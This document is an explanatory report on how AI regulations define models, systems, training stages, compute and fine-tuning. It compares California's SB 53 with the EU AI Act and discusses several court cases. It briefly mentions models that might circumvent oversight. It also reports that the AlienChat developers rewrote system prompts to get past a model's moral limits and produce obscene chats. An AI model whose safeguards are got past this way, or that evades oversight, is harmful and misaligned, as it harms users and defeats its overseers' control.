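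OpenAI has two frameworks. It presents the *Frontier Governance Framework* for compliance with California's law and the European code. The *Preparedness Framework* sets out the company's own approach, may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on legal compute thresholds. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and "in some cases internally" where a model might circumvent oversight. If OpenAI skipped a review before ordinary staff use, California therefore probably could not treat this as a breach of the published framework.

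Under the compliance document, OpenAI will decide at least every six months whether to update the safety report on each of its most capable models. It can skip an update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if a more capable one is due within a month. OpenAI can also rewrite the framework. It promises to publish material changes and its reasons within 30 days of making them, so outsiders would learn of a new definition after it had taken effect.

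The Preparedness Framework has weaker backing. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the framework's coverage of misaligned models in internal use but concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment", because its sections on safeguards rarely state how much assurance the safeguards must provide. Outside scrutiny may help. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would independently evaluate the company's models, safeguards and monitoring, an arrangement OpenAI entered voluntarily.

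State attorneys general have stronger leverage over OpenAI because they obtained commitments on safety decisions when the company restructured. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, argues that these commitments leave the OpenAI nonprofit in control of those decisions and answerable for the July incident. It also warns that the nonprofit may lack the staff and access it needs to use that control.

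## The difference between an AI model and an AI system

A regulator has to decide what a life cycle describes before asking which stage it has reached. Suppose the Californian company replaces the language model behind its chatbot in September. The chatbot, on sale since June, stays on sale under the same name, but the old model has left the product and the new one has just entered service. Whether the regulator tracks the chatbot or the model also affects who owes which duty, because the EU's AI Act has one set of duties for providers of high-risk AI systems and another for providers of general-purpose AI models.

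Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, surveyed existing definitions of both terms. They searched three academic databases for papers published since 2012 in which a word such as "definition" or "taxonomy" appeared within four words of "AI model", "AI system" or a synonym. After removing duplicates and papers on single fields such as medicine, they screened 896 papers and kept 37. They also read more than 80 official documents, mostly laws, standards and policy papers from the EU, the United States and China.

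The two searches produced 83 definitions of system terms and 43 of model terms. Some definitions turned up in both searches and were counted twice, so the rough two-to-one ratio is more informative than either total. Many of the model definitions describe a model only by its role in a system, or define a subtype such as a general-purpose model without first defining "model". The survey is weaker on non-English sources, and the team read only excerpts of some ISO standards because the full texts are paywalled.

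### How the OECD's wording spread

Sun and colleagues trace most institutional definitions to the OECD's, which they trace to a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. In the textbook, a model is a program's knowledge of how the world works. A household robot might use one to predict that food in a closed fridge is spoiling, while another part of the robot decides what to do. A large language model does not fit this description well, because it produces the answer or chooses the action itself.

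In 2019 the OECD distinguished an AI system's model, an "actionable representation" of the system's environment, from its "operational logic", the part that decides what to do. In 2022 it replaced operational logic with the AI model in its diagram, but still described a model as a representation in the text. By 2024 it also counted any function that turns inputs into outputs as a model. Sun and colleagues found five descriptions of a model in the 2024 document. In some, the system refers to the model before acting, while in others the model determines the action.

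The evidence that definitions share an OECD origin is stronger for "system" than for "model". NIST cites the OECD for its definition of a system, and the final text of the AI Act moved closer to the OECD's wording while the OECD was revising that wording with the Act in mind. ISO/IEC 22989 took its definition of a model from older standards, and the OECD acknowledges that "different interpretations of the word 'model' exist". The OECD did not intend its definition of a system to allocate liability, but the AI Act uses similar wording to decide who owes legal duties.

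### The definitions compared

| Text | AI model | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| OECD (2024) | A "core component" of a system that makes inferences from inputs to produce outputs, among other descriptions | A machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence its surroundings |
| EU AI Act | No general definition; a general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks | Close to the OECD's |
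| SB 53 | An "engineered or machine-based system", described much as the OECD describes a system | No definition |
| ISO/IEC 22989 with draft amendment | A representation of something, such as a process or data, that is used in an AI system | An "engineered system" |
| Sun and colleagues | Trained parameters and their architecture | One or more models, an interface to the outside, and the configuration connecting these and any other components |

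Under the AI Act's recitals, a model is an essential component of a system but needs other components, such as a user interface, to become one. This distinction does not establish which parts of a product belong to the model. According to Sun and colleagues, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines for model providers do not clearly establish this either.

California's law is harder to interpret. SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, defines an AI model in almost the same words as the OECD uses for a system. Read literally, that definition could cover the whole chatbot, including its filters and standing instructions. Replacing a filter would then modify the model, and the company would have to decide whether the change was substantial enough to need a new transparency report.

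Other parts of SB 53 point to a narrower meaning of "model". Deploying a model includes making it available for combination with "other software", and the definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm from such a combination if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. These clauses make little sense if the surrounding software is already part of the model. A court would probably prefer the narrower reading, but the broader one has an advantage for safety. Under it, a company that connected its model to hacking tools without changing any parameters would have altered something the law regulates. Sun and colleagues argue that legislators who want this coverage should extend the law's scope explicitly and leave the technical meaning of "model" alone.

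Developers' labels have changed as their products have grown. OpenAI published a "Model Card" for GPT-3 but a "System Card" for GPT-4, and Anthropic made the same change with Claude 3.7. Google DeepMind's document for Gemini 3 Pro is still called a "Model Card", although it covers safety filtering in the product. An auditor comparing these documents couldn't rely on their titles and would have to check what each one covers.

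### Testing the boundary on parts of a product

Sun and colleagues' proposed definition of a model is meant for neural networks, the technology behind current generative models. "Architecture" here means the exact specification of the calculations. It belongs to the model because the parameters cannot compute anything without it. Any other part belongs to a model only if it is a component of the system and consists of trained parameters. Several trained parts form a single model if they produce one result together and cannot do so separately.

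A system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, is text, so it falls outside the model. Settings such as temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token, also fall outside it. But a new system prompt can change behaviour enough to matter for safety, which makes the definition of a model a poor guide to when a developer should repeat its tests.

**Adapters.** An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that changes how an existing model behaves. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the usual method, engineers freeze the model's original parameters and train two narrow matrices for each parameter matrix they want to adjust. If W is the original matrix, the adapted model uses

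W′ = W + BA,

where B and A are the new matrices. For a W with 4,096 rows and columns, or about 16.8 million parameters, B and A might together have 65,536, about 0.4% as many.

Sun and colleagues count the adapter as part of the model because it adjusts the model's parameters and does nothing by itself. The software firm that trains an adapter on insurance claims has therefore changed the Californian company's model, even though the original file is intact. This does not settle whether the result is a new model.

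Courts may not need to classify an adapter to decide who is liable for it. Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026) describes a Chinese case in which a user of an image-generation platform trained a LoRA adapter on pictures of Medusa, a character from an animated series. Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) reports that a Shanghai court held the user directly liable for copyright infringement but cleared the platform, which had a complaints procedure and terms protecting intellectual property. The outcome depended on what each party had done and whether the platform was at fault.

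Some output filters are lists of banned words, while others are trained classifiers with their own parameters. Sun and colleagues are inconsistent about the trained kind. In their component tests, they treat such a filter as part of the model in some cases, but when they discuss EU law, they call filters parts of the system. Their rule about single results could resolve this inconsistency. Under that rule, a classifier that can judge text without the language model is a second, smaller model inside the same system.

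The EU's Code of Practice lists filtering among the ways a provider can reduce the risks of a general-purpose model. So providers are expected to meet a duty that applies to the model partly by using components outside it. That works while the company runs the product on its own computers, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the filter. Sun and colleagues argue that a company selling a model bundled with filters still has all the duties of a model provider, and they support a proposal that providers document where they draw the boundary of their model.

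If an insurer connects a language model to a retrieval database of its policy documents, the documents are outside the model because they are data, not trained parameters. Training data is different, according to Sun and colleagues, because it shaped the parameters, so a dispute over it concerns the model.

The software that searches the documents is harder to classify. Sun and colleagues state that a component that only retrieves data is not an AI model. But the ISO/IEC draft notes that a product can search by using a language model to turn the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Such a search tool contains trained parameters, so it includes a model by Sun and colleagues' own definition. They also leave open whether the database is part of the system or external to it, though they treat it as a system component elsewhere.

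In a mixture-of-experts model, a routing mechanism sends each token to a few specialised groups of parameters. Sun and colleagues treat the routing mechanism and the groups as one model, because they work together and were not designed to run separately. They do not discuss products whose router picks among several complete models, perhaps sending easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to a stronger model. Under their rule, these would be separate models, since each can answer without the others. The router would be ordinary system software if it followed written rules, and another small model if it had been trained.

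The distinction could determine whether a product crosses a compute threshold. Suppose a product routes among three models, each trained with 6 × 10^25 operations. Each model is below California's threshold of 10^26. If the whole product is the "model", as a literal reading of SB 53 allows, the total is 1.8 × 10^26, which is above the threshold. The company would have a good argument against adding the three together, because the statute counts "the original training run" and later changes to a preceding model, which suggests one original run for each model.

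### AlienChat and a second Chinese case

Sun and colleagues apply their definitions to three legal disputes. The first concerns AlienChat, a companion chatbot whose two developers connected it to a foreign company's language model in 2023. According to the trial judgment, as reported in 扬子晚报's *国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026), the developers wrote and modified system prompts to get past the model's moral limits. The app had about 24,000 paying users. Police experts sampled 12,495 chats from 150 of these users and classed 3,618 as obscene. Of the 150 users, 141 had at least one chat classed as obscene. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted both developers of producing obscene material for profit. It sentenced one developer to four years in prison and the other to eighteen months.

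The developers argued that the language model could already write sexual content. The prosecution pointed to what the developers had built around it, and the court agreed with the prosecution. Sun and colleagues reach the same conclusion from their definitions, since the developers had changed the system but not the model. The distinction helps show where the behaviour came from. But if the developers had used an adapter to make the model more explicit, they would have changed the model itself, and they would hardly have been less responsible.

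Most of the legal argument was about which offence the developers had committed. 刘 (2026), in *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变*, reports that the prosecution charged them with disseminating obscene material, but the trial court convicted them of producing it. On 3 December 2026 the appeal court changed the conviction to producing and disseminating, and left the sentences unchanged. A definition of an AI model could not have settled which offence applied, because that was a question of Chinese criminal law.

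A court in Yuyao, in eastern China, used looser language in a similar case. Six people had built a service that generated obscene chats and images, partly by rewriting system prompts. According to 法治日报's *训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026), the judge said they had in effect "trained" a general-purpose model into a criminal tool. Rewriting a prompt is not training in the technical sense. The loose usage caused no problem here, because the court based liability on the defendants' substantial control over the output. But if a law attached duties to training, the same usage could make anyone who writes a system prompt a developer.

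### Italy's order against ChatGPT

In March 2023 the Italian data protection authority temporarily banned ChatGPT from processing Italian users' personal data. It lifted the ban in April on condition that OpenAI took several measures, including an information campaign. In late 2024 it fined the company €15 million. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) reported that the authority found OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

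The ban applied to a service, which is a system, while the complaint about training concerned the model. Switching off the service stopped people in Italy from using it but did not change the model's parameters. According to Sun and colleagues, OpenAI did not publicly say whether it had removed or isolated the personal data used in earlier training. OpenAI supplied both the model and the service, so the authority could address every demand to it. If a separate firm had run the chatbot, that firm could have published notices and blocked users but could not have retrained the model.

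A Rome court annulled the fine on 18 March 2026, the date on the paper by Sun and colleagues, which reports the fine as still standing. The court ruled only on jurisdiction, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine* (2026). Under the GDPR, one national authority leads on a company's cross-border activities in Europe. Ireland's authority had taken that role for OpenAI in February 2024, so Italy's no longer had the power to issue a final decision that November. Whether OpenAI had a legal basis for its training remains undecided.

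### Clearview AI

Clearview AI sells a search engine for faces. A trained algorithm turns a photograph into a facial vector, a list of numbers describing the face, and the product compares that vector with those in a database built from images on public websites. Under Sun and colleagues' definition, the algorithm is the model and the database is another part of the system.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and other groups sued Clearview under an Illinois biometric privacy law, and the parties settled in 2022. The ACLU's *Settlement Agreement & Release* bars the company from giving most private businesses and individuals in the United States access to the database, but it does not restrict the algorithm. Clearview's chief executive told Gizmodo that the company could still sell the algorithm to businesses "without its database" if it obtained consent.

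In the Clearview settlement, the boundary between model and system affected what the company could sell, but only to some customers. Government agencies outside Illinois may use the algorithm and database together. The agreement has its own definition of "Clearview App", which means the database. Clearview settled without admitting liability, and no court ruled that the algorithm was lawful.

Regulators in the EU, Canada and Australia treated the vectors as biometric data linked to identifiable people and acted against the whole process, from collecting photographs to storing vectors. Sun and colleagues accept that the outcomes differed mainly because privacy laws differed.

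The settlement also required Clearview to delete the vectors it held before it stopped selling access to private customers. It may recreate them while operating under an exemption in the Illinois law, and according to the agreement, it would do so or already had. Clearview kept the algorithm and the photographs and could rebuild the database, so deleting the old vectors did not retire the system.

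## Pre-training, mid-training and post-training

Several safety duties depend on how much training a model has had and when it took place. California uses the total computation in training to decide whether a model is a frontier model. The EU sets a lower threshold and presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers divide training into stages but disagree about where one ends and the next begins, and the two jurisdictions count different work toward their thresholds.

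### What happens in each stage

Pre-training has one objective, predicting the next token. Mid-training usually keeps that objective but switches to selected data, such as mathematics, code and long documents. Post-training has several objectives: supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning.

Mid-training is a recent addition. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) divides the making and use of generative AI into eight stages for copyright analysis, including pre-training and fine-tuning but not mid-training. The term reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024, according to *OctoThinker* (2025), which offers its own definition because it found no agreed one.

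Two surveys tried to settle the matter in October 2025. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, found that developers were using the word for different things. For the makers of phi-3.5, it was the phase that added multilingual and long-document data. For the makers of Yi-Lightning, it was a transitional period in which the mix of data shifted, while the OLMo 2 team associated it with lowering the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Mo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Mid-Training of Large Language Models*, treat better data, a falling learning rate and longer context as three parts of one stage. (Context is the amount of text that a model can take in at once. Developers call the gradual lowering of the learning rate "annealing".)

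*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines mid-training more simply, as any phase between pre-training and post-training. Such a phase typically uses less data than pre-training and more than post-training. This definition works only if everyone agrees where pre-training ends and post-training begins.

### How much computation each stage takes

Every token takes roughly the same amount of computation to train on, so token counts give a first estimate of each stage's share of the computation. Mo and colleagues' survey lists 30 trillion tokens of general data for Qwen3, 5 trillion in annealing and about half a trillion of long text. The last two make up 15% of the total. The equivalent share is 25% for MiMo-7B and under 1% for DeepSeek-V3. These figures need some care, since the survey puts the annealing phase of Llama 3's largest model at 40 million tokens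 in one place and 40 billion in another.

The survey also describes all three of Qwen3's phases as pre-training. An auditor who asked how much data was used to pre-train Qwen3 could therefore get an honest answer of either 30 trillion or 35.5 trillion tokens. The choice between them would change when pre-training ended, but not the total compute.

Some technical reports break down the computation used in training. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and *EngGPT2* (2026) cover models that their developers pre-trained themselves. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) and *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) cover models built from existing ones, and their figures leave out the training of those earlier models. Thomson Reuters built Thomson on the open-weight model Qwen3.5 for legal and other professional work. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one AI chip.

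| Model | Measure | Pre-training | Mid-training and longer context | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | GPU-hours | 95.6% | 4.3% | 0.2% |
| EngGPT2 | FLOP | 96.9% | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| Indic-first model | GPU-hours | 47.5% (continued) | 18.7% | 33.8% |
| Thomson-1.0-Large | FLOP | 54.5% (continued) | None listed | 45.5% |

Each stage's share of training depends on whether it is measured in tokens, GPU-hours or operations. Extending DeepSeek-V3's context length took under 1% of the model's training tokens but more than 4% of its GPU-hours, probably because long passages need more computation per token. EngGPT2's mid-training used almost 5% of the GPU-hours but 2% of the floating-point operations, because the chips ran at 8% of their peak speed, compared with 21% in pre-training. A law that counted GPU-hours would therefore weigh the stages differently from one that counted operations.

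Post-training was a small final step in the first two models but nearly half the work in Thomson. Reinforcement learning alone accounted for 44% of Thomson's computation and ran for more than eight days, compared with twelve days for continued pre-training. These figures don't show how the largest developers divide their compute, and the proportions may not hold for the models that California's law covers. EngGPT2 took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP in total and Thomson's added training took 4.6 × 10^23, both far below the law's threshold.

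### Where the stages run together

Supervised fine-tuning usually uses requests paired with good answers, but developers now use this data earlier. Mo and colleagues report that the makers of Pangu Pro MoE raised its share of the training mix to 20% in their final annealing phase. They also report that DeepSeek found that adding five million instruction samples late in pre-training brought gains comparable to those from supervised fine-tuning. If developers can teach the same behaviour in either stage, they can easily avoid a rule that applies only to post-training, even by accident.

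*It's All Training* (2026) removes the stages almost entirely. Its developers turned about 58,000 Wikipedia articles into synthetic questions, answers and reasoning, and trained small models on the result with no supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning afterwards. One model with 600 million parameters scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests than two others of the same design, which had trained on Wikipedia text or educational PDFs and then had a short round of post-training. The method may not work for much larger models, but a duty to test a model "after post-training" would never apply to one built this way. Two of the smaller models still finished with a phase on longer passages, which Mo and colleagues would class as mid-training.

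The content of the data doesn't identify the stage either. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) experiments with using the same 200,000 solved reasoning puzzles in a separate mid-training stage, mixed into pre-training, or mixed into reinforcement learning. A company that had to list its pre-training data would include the puzzles only if it had mixed them into pre-training.

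The term "continued pre-training" causes more confusion. Tu and colleagues distinguish it from mid-training, which keeps some of the original data and carries on from the earlier learning rate so that the model doesn't lose its general abilities. They describe continued pre-training as adding specialist data without these precautions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that people sometimes use the two terms interchangeably. An outsider would need access to the developer's training settings to apply Tu and colleagues' distinction.

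Thomson shows that a model can undergo "pre-training" after another company has post-trained it. Chen and colleagues began with a version of Qwen3.5 that could already follow instructions and reason, so its original developer had finished post-training. They then gave it continued pre-training, preference training and two rounds of reinforcement learning. They describe their method as mid-training and post-training, but their compute table calls the first step continued pre-training.

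Distillation can leave some of the training behind a model's abilities out of that model's record entirely. DeepSeek-V3's post-training took only 5,000 GPU-hours, but during that stage DeepSeek transferred reasoning ability from its R1 models. The 5,000 hours do not include the training of R1.

### When training begins and ends

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models "before and during training", as appropriate. In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, Belfield (2025) proposed that companies announce a frontier training run in advance, either publicly or to trusted parties such as their home governments. The announcement would describe the data and give the expected start and end dates, compute and capabilities.

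With the dates, government safety institutes could have testers ready when training finishes. Officials could also compare the length of the run with the compute and the size of the dataset, and ask questions if the figures were inconsistent. Companies may object that competitors could use the dates to predict when a new product will come out. Belfield accepts that this is a real drawback and would weigh it against the public benefit.

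The proposal assumes that a training run has clear start and end dates, but the Californian company would have trouble supplying them. Suppose it made small test runs in May of the year before launch, generated synthetic data in June, and started its large pre-training run in July. In November it switched to selected data, and in December it began reinforcement learning, which was still going when staff started using the model in February. Depending on the definition, training began in May, June or July and ended in November, in December or not at all. Testers who arrived for the "end of training" in November would examine a model that had not yet undergone reinforcement learning, and they might learn little about the one that fifty firms received in April.

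The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) start a model's life cycle at the large pre-training run, the foundational run that builds its general capabilities. They exclude smaller experiments before that run. The life cycle includes everything the provider does to the model afterwards, even once the model is on the market. Changes made by another company fall under separate rules.

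This gives providers a start date they can easily identify and makes the end date less important. A provider must estimate its compute before the large run starts. If the estimate meets the threshold of 10^25, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks. If the estimate is lower, the provider must keep checking its compute throughout the model's life cycle.

Two difficulties remain. The synthetic data from June can count towards the model's compute, even though the company generated it before the life cycle began. The Act's preamble also describes training compute as covering work to improve a model "prior to deployment", which suggests that the count stops at some point, but the instruction to keep checking throughout the life cycle suggests that it doesn't. A provider that continues reinforcement learning after launch could argue for either reading.

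California's law covers a frontier developer from the moment it has "initiated the training", but does not define "initiated". The company could be covered from July or, on a broader reading, from its test runs in May. The word "run" also varies in meaning outside the law. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), which examines what developers disclose about pre-training, uses a measure of compute for the "final training run" that covers every stage of training. California's "original training run" must mean something narrower, because the statute lists fine-tuning and reinforcement learning separately.

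### What counts as training compute

California's statute names only the original run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications" by the developer. The European Commission has written a detailed list, but it isn't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the Act.

The guidelines use two measures of training compute. For general-purpose models without systemic risk, training compute covers only the operations that contribute directly to updating the parameters. To determine whether a model reaches 10^25, a provider must use a broader cumulative figure, which generally includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

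| Work | California | EU, for the 10^25 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts |
| The developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Not mentioned | Counts, including discarded samples |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | Not mentioned | Need not count |
| Training a parent model for distillation | Not mentioned | Need not count |
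| Training a separate reward model | Not mentioned | Need not count |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | Not mentioned | Need not count |
| Failed experiments | Not mentioned | Need not count |

If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the European Commission counts the computation for all 100, because the company needed them all to find the ten. If the company publishes the samples, it does not have to count the computation for any of them, because other developers may be unable to tell public synthetic data from other public text.

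That exception can exclude most of the compute. The final corpus for *It's All Training* took about 4.4 × 10^21 FLOP to produce, by its developers' estimate. Training the 600-million-parameter model on it took about 5.6 × 10^20 FLOP by the six-operations rule, roughly an eighth as much. Since the corpus is public, only the training compute would have to count. A company close to the threshold could lower its total by publishing its data, though competitors could then use the data too.

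Under the rule on distillation, a developer need not count the computation used to train the parent model, but must count the computation used when the parent generates private training data for the smaller model. A developer with a powerful parent model can therefore pass on much of its ability while counting only a small part of the computation that produced that ability.

Chen and colleagues used the EU's method to estimate the compute used to train Thomson. They multiplied the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed the chips achieved, and got 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP. They included the chips that ran other models to score Thomson's answers during reinforcement learning. They left out the training of Qwen3.5, although under the guidelines providers should count the compute behind existing parameters that they build on. If Qwen3.5 was trained on as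 many tokens as Qwen3, its training took about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, given its 17 billion active parameters. Including it would make the total roughly nine times larger but still below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so their conclusion that Thomson falls below the threshold would probably stand.

Their estimate has another weakness, which other estimates probably share. They measured the achieved speed on a smaller model, and for reinforcement learning it varied by about a third either way in the longer round and nearly half in the shorter one. If every stage were off by its full margin in the same direction, the total would change by about 17%, which is within the 30% that the European Commission accepts.

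### A model near California's threshold

Suppose the Californian company's records show 8.0 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training, 1.5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning and 1.0 × 10^25 for generating private synthetic data. The first two clearly count in California:

8.0 × 10^25 + 1.5 × 10^25 = 9.5 × 10^25.

This is 5% below the threshold of 10^26, so the company has no frontier model and owes no transparency report for it. With the synthetic data, the total is

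9.5 × 10^25 + 1.0 × 10^25 = 1.05 × 10^26,

and the company is over the threshold. In the EU the question would make no difference here, because pre-training alone is eight times the European threshold.

The statute can support either answer. The count "shall include" the original run and later changes, and a list introduced this way need not be complete. The company also generated the data only for training. On the other hand, a model that writes text isn't being trained, and everything on the list is a form of training or modification. A company that paid people to write the same examples would also add nothing to its count for their work.

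Reinforcement learning makes the narrower reading harder to defend. The statute expressly counts reinforcement learning, which includes generating the model's attempts at each task, a process much like generating synthetic data. If the company instead had the model write a million solutions in advance and used only the correct ones for ordinary training, the narrower reading would exclude the computation used to write them, although the operations would be nearly the same.

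Much of the compute in reinforcement learning can go to steps other than updating the model's parameters. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates the compute from three parts: producing the attempts, running them through a reference copy of the model, and updating the parameters. For each token, the first two parts each take about two operations per parameter and the third takes about six, so updates make up 60% of the total. In an experiment with AI agents, *Divergent Paths* (2026) found that updates took only 11% and generation took 89%. The generation figure includes the text that the agents read as well as what they wrote. It also includes groups in which every attempt earned the same score. These groups taught the model nothing, and the training process dropped them.

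The company therefore needs to know what its figure of 1.5 × 10^25 covers. If its engineers logged only the parameter updates, and these account for 60% of reinforcement learning compute, then reinforcement learning would take 2.5 × 10^25 in full. That would bring the total to 1.05 × 10^26, even without synthetic data. If the share is 11%, reinforcement learning alone would take about 1.4 × 10^26. If the figure already includes everything, the total stays at 9.5 × 10^25 and the result again depends on the synthetic data.

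California's Department of Technology could raise the question in its annual recommendations, and New York's regulator could settle it for the RAISE Act with a rule. Until this is clearer, a cautious company would count its private synthetic data and record how it reached the total, as the European Commission already expects providers to do.

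## Fine-tuning, and when a changed model counts as a new one

Companies often train a finished model further, whether it is their own or another developer's. A regulator then has to decide whether the result is a new model and, if so, which company is responsible for it. People usually call this further training "fine-tuning", but they use the term in two senses.

### Two senses of fine-tuning

In its broad sense, fine-tuning is any further training of an existing model. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, defines it as changing some or all of a model's weights with a training algorithm. This definition includes reinforcement learning, distillation and further next-token prediction on unlabelled text, though many developers would call the last of these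 continued pre-training. *The regulation of fine-tuning* (Hacker and Holweg) also includes reinforcement learning but treats distillation as a separate and deeper change.

In the narrow sense, fine-tuning adapts a model to a particular task or field. The software firm that trains the Californian company's model on insurance claims is fine-tuning it in both senses. The Californian company's own reinforcement learning, which gives the model general skills, is fine-tuning only in the broad sense.

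The European Commission uses both senses in its guidelines on general-purpose models. A footnote on the life cycle lists "fine-tuning for specialisation" as one of several possible enhancements after pre-training. The annex on compute quotes the AI Act's preamble, which gives pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples of work that counts towards training compute. Fine-tuning there presumably means post-training in general. California's law uses the term more narrowly, since it lists reinforcement learning separately. A licence that allowed customers to "fine-tune" a model could leave them unsure whether they may use reinforcement learning.

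### One model for its whole life

Neither sense determines when further training produces a new model. Pacchiardi and colleagues conclude that there is no objective dividing line, and compare the problem to the old puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after every part has been replaced. A line is still legally necessary because providers must document each model and publish a summary of its training data.

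The Commission's guidelines start a model's life cycle at the large pre-training run and treat all the provider's later work as work on the same model, however much computation it takes. This includes work that another firm does on the provider's behalf. The Commission chose this broad view because developers distil, merge and compress models during development, which makes it hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins.

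Product names are therefore a poor guide to whether a model is new. Suppose the Californian company launches Model 4 in June and, after four more months of reinforcement learning, sells the result as Model 5. The EU counts these as one model, and the company must keep a single set of documentation up to date. If the company then pre-trains a replacement from scratch and calls it Model 5.1, that is a new model, although the name suggests a small update.

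A smaller model distilled from Model 5 would be harder to classify. If the company gave it its own large pre-training run, it would probably be a new model. If the company removed some of Model 5's parameters and briefly retrained the rest, the result would look more like later work on the same model. The Commission mentions distillation as a reason for its broad definition but gives no example of how to classify a distilled model.

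The rule also affects deadlines. Providers that placed a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission applies that deadline throughout the model's life cycle. A company that launched a model in July 2025 and trained it heavily in 2026 could therefore argue that the new version keeps the 2027 deadline. A competitor that launched a newly pre-trained model in 2026 would have to comply at once, even if the two models were equally capable.

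The main safety benefit is that the provider of a model with systemic risk must keep assessing that risk throughout the model's life cycle, and cannot avoid this by describing an update as minor. But a safety report on "the model" may describe a version very different from the one customers now use, so an auditor also needs the version and date of each test.

### When someone else changes the model

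Different rules apply to a downstream modifier, which is someone who modifies a model but is not its original provider or acting for that provider. The Commission will treat the modifier as the provider of the modified model only if there is a "significant change" in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An "indicative criterion" for such a change is that the modification used more than one-third of the original model's training compute.

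The modifier's duties depend on whether the original model has systemic risk. For an ordinary general-purpose model, the modifier has to document only its own changes and training data. If the original has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

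The Commission made the threshold relative so that it would treat large and small models alike. By the six-operations rule, training a model with P parameters on D tokens takes about 6PD operations, and further training on d tokens takes about 6Pd. The ratio is

6Pd / 6PD = d / D,

so the size of the model cancels out. For ordinary training, the test amounts to asking whether the modifier used more than a third as many tokens as the original developer. If the original developer used 17 trillion tokens, the modifier would need more than 5.6 trillion. A software firm with 2 billion tokens of insurance claims would use about 0.01% as many as the original developer and come nowhere near the threshold.

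The calculation requires the original model's compute, which many developers keep private. If the modifier cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold, which is one-third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

Suppose a firm spends 5 × 10^24 FLOP modifying a model that took 3 × 10^25 to train. If it knows the original figure, the threshold is

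3 × 10^25 / 3 = 10^25,

and the firm has used only half of that. It does not become a provider on this test. If it can neither find nor estimate the figure, the threshold is

10^25 / 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24,

and the firm is well over it. The same training on the same model makes the firm a provider in one case but not in the other.

The fixed figure is cautious because it assumes that the original model was only just large enough for the presumption of systemic risk. If the original developer keeps the model's training compute secret, its customers can take on duties they would not otherwise have. A modifier therefore has a strong reason to ask the developer for the compute figure, or at least to try to estimate it from the number of parameters and the likely amount of training data.

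An estimate of the original model's training compute can change whether a modified model exceeds the threshold, as with Thomson, the legal model that Chen and colleagues built on Qwen3.5. Thomson's added training took 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP. If Qwen3.5 took about 3.6 × 10^24, as its size and its predecessor's training data suggest, the threshold is one-third of that, or 1.2 × 10^24, and Thomson is below it. With no estimate, the threshold for a model without systemic risk is one-third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22. Thomson's continued pre-training alone, at about 2.5 × 10^23, is more than seven times that. A rough estimate is enough here, since Thomson would stay below the threshold even if the true figure for Qwen3.5 were half as large.

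### What changed from the draft

The European Commission's draft *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (April 2025) distinguished "distinct models" from "model versions". The final text of July 2025 dropped that distinction and changed several rules.

| Point | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| The original provider's own later changes | Could create a distinct model if they used enough compute | Never create a new model |
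| Threshold for a downstream modifier | About 3 × 10^21 FLOP, or 3 × 10^24 for systemic-risk duties | One-third of the original's compute |
| Threshold if the original's compute is unknown | The same fixed figures | About 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or 3.3 × 10^24 if the original has systemic risk |
| Modification that takes the combined compute past 10^25 | Modifier owes systemic-risk duties if it knows or should know the original figure | No separate rule |
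| Effect of passing the threshold | Presumption | "Indicative criterion" |

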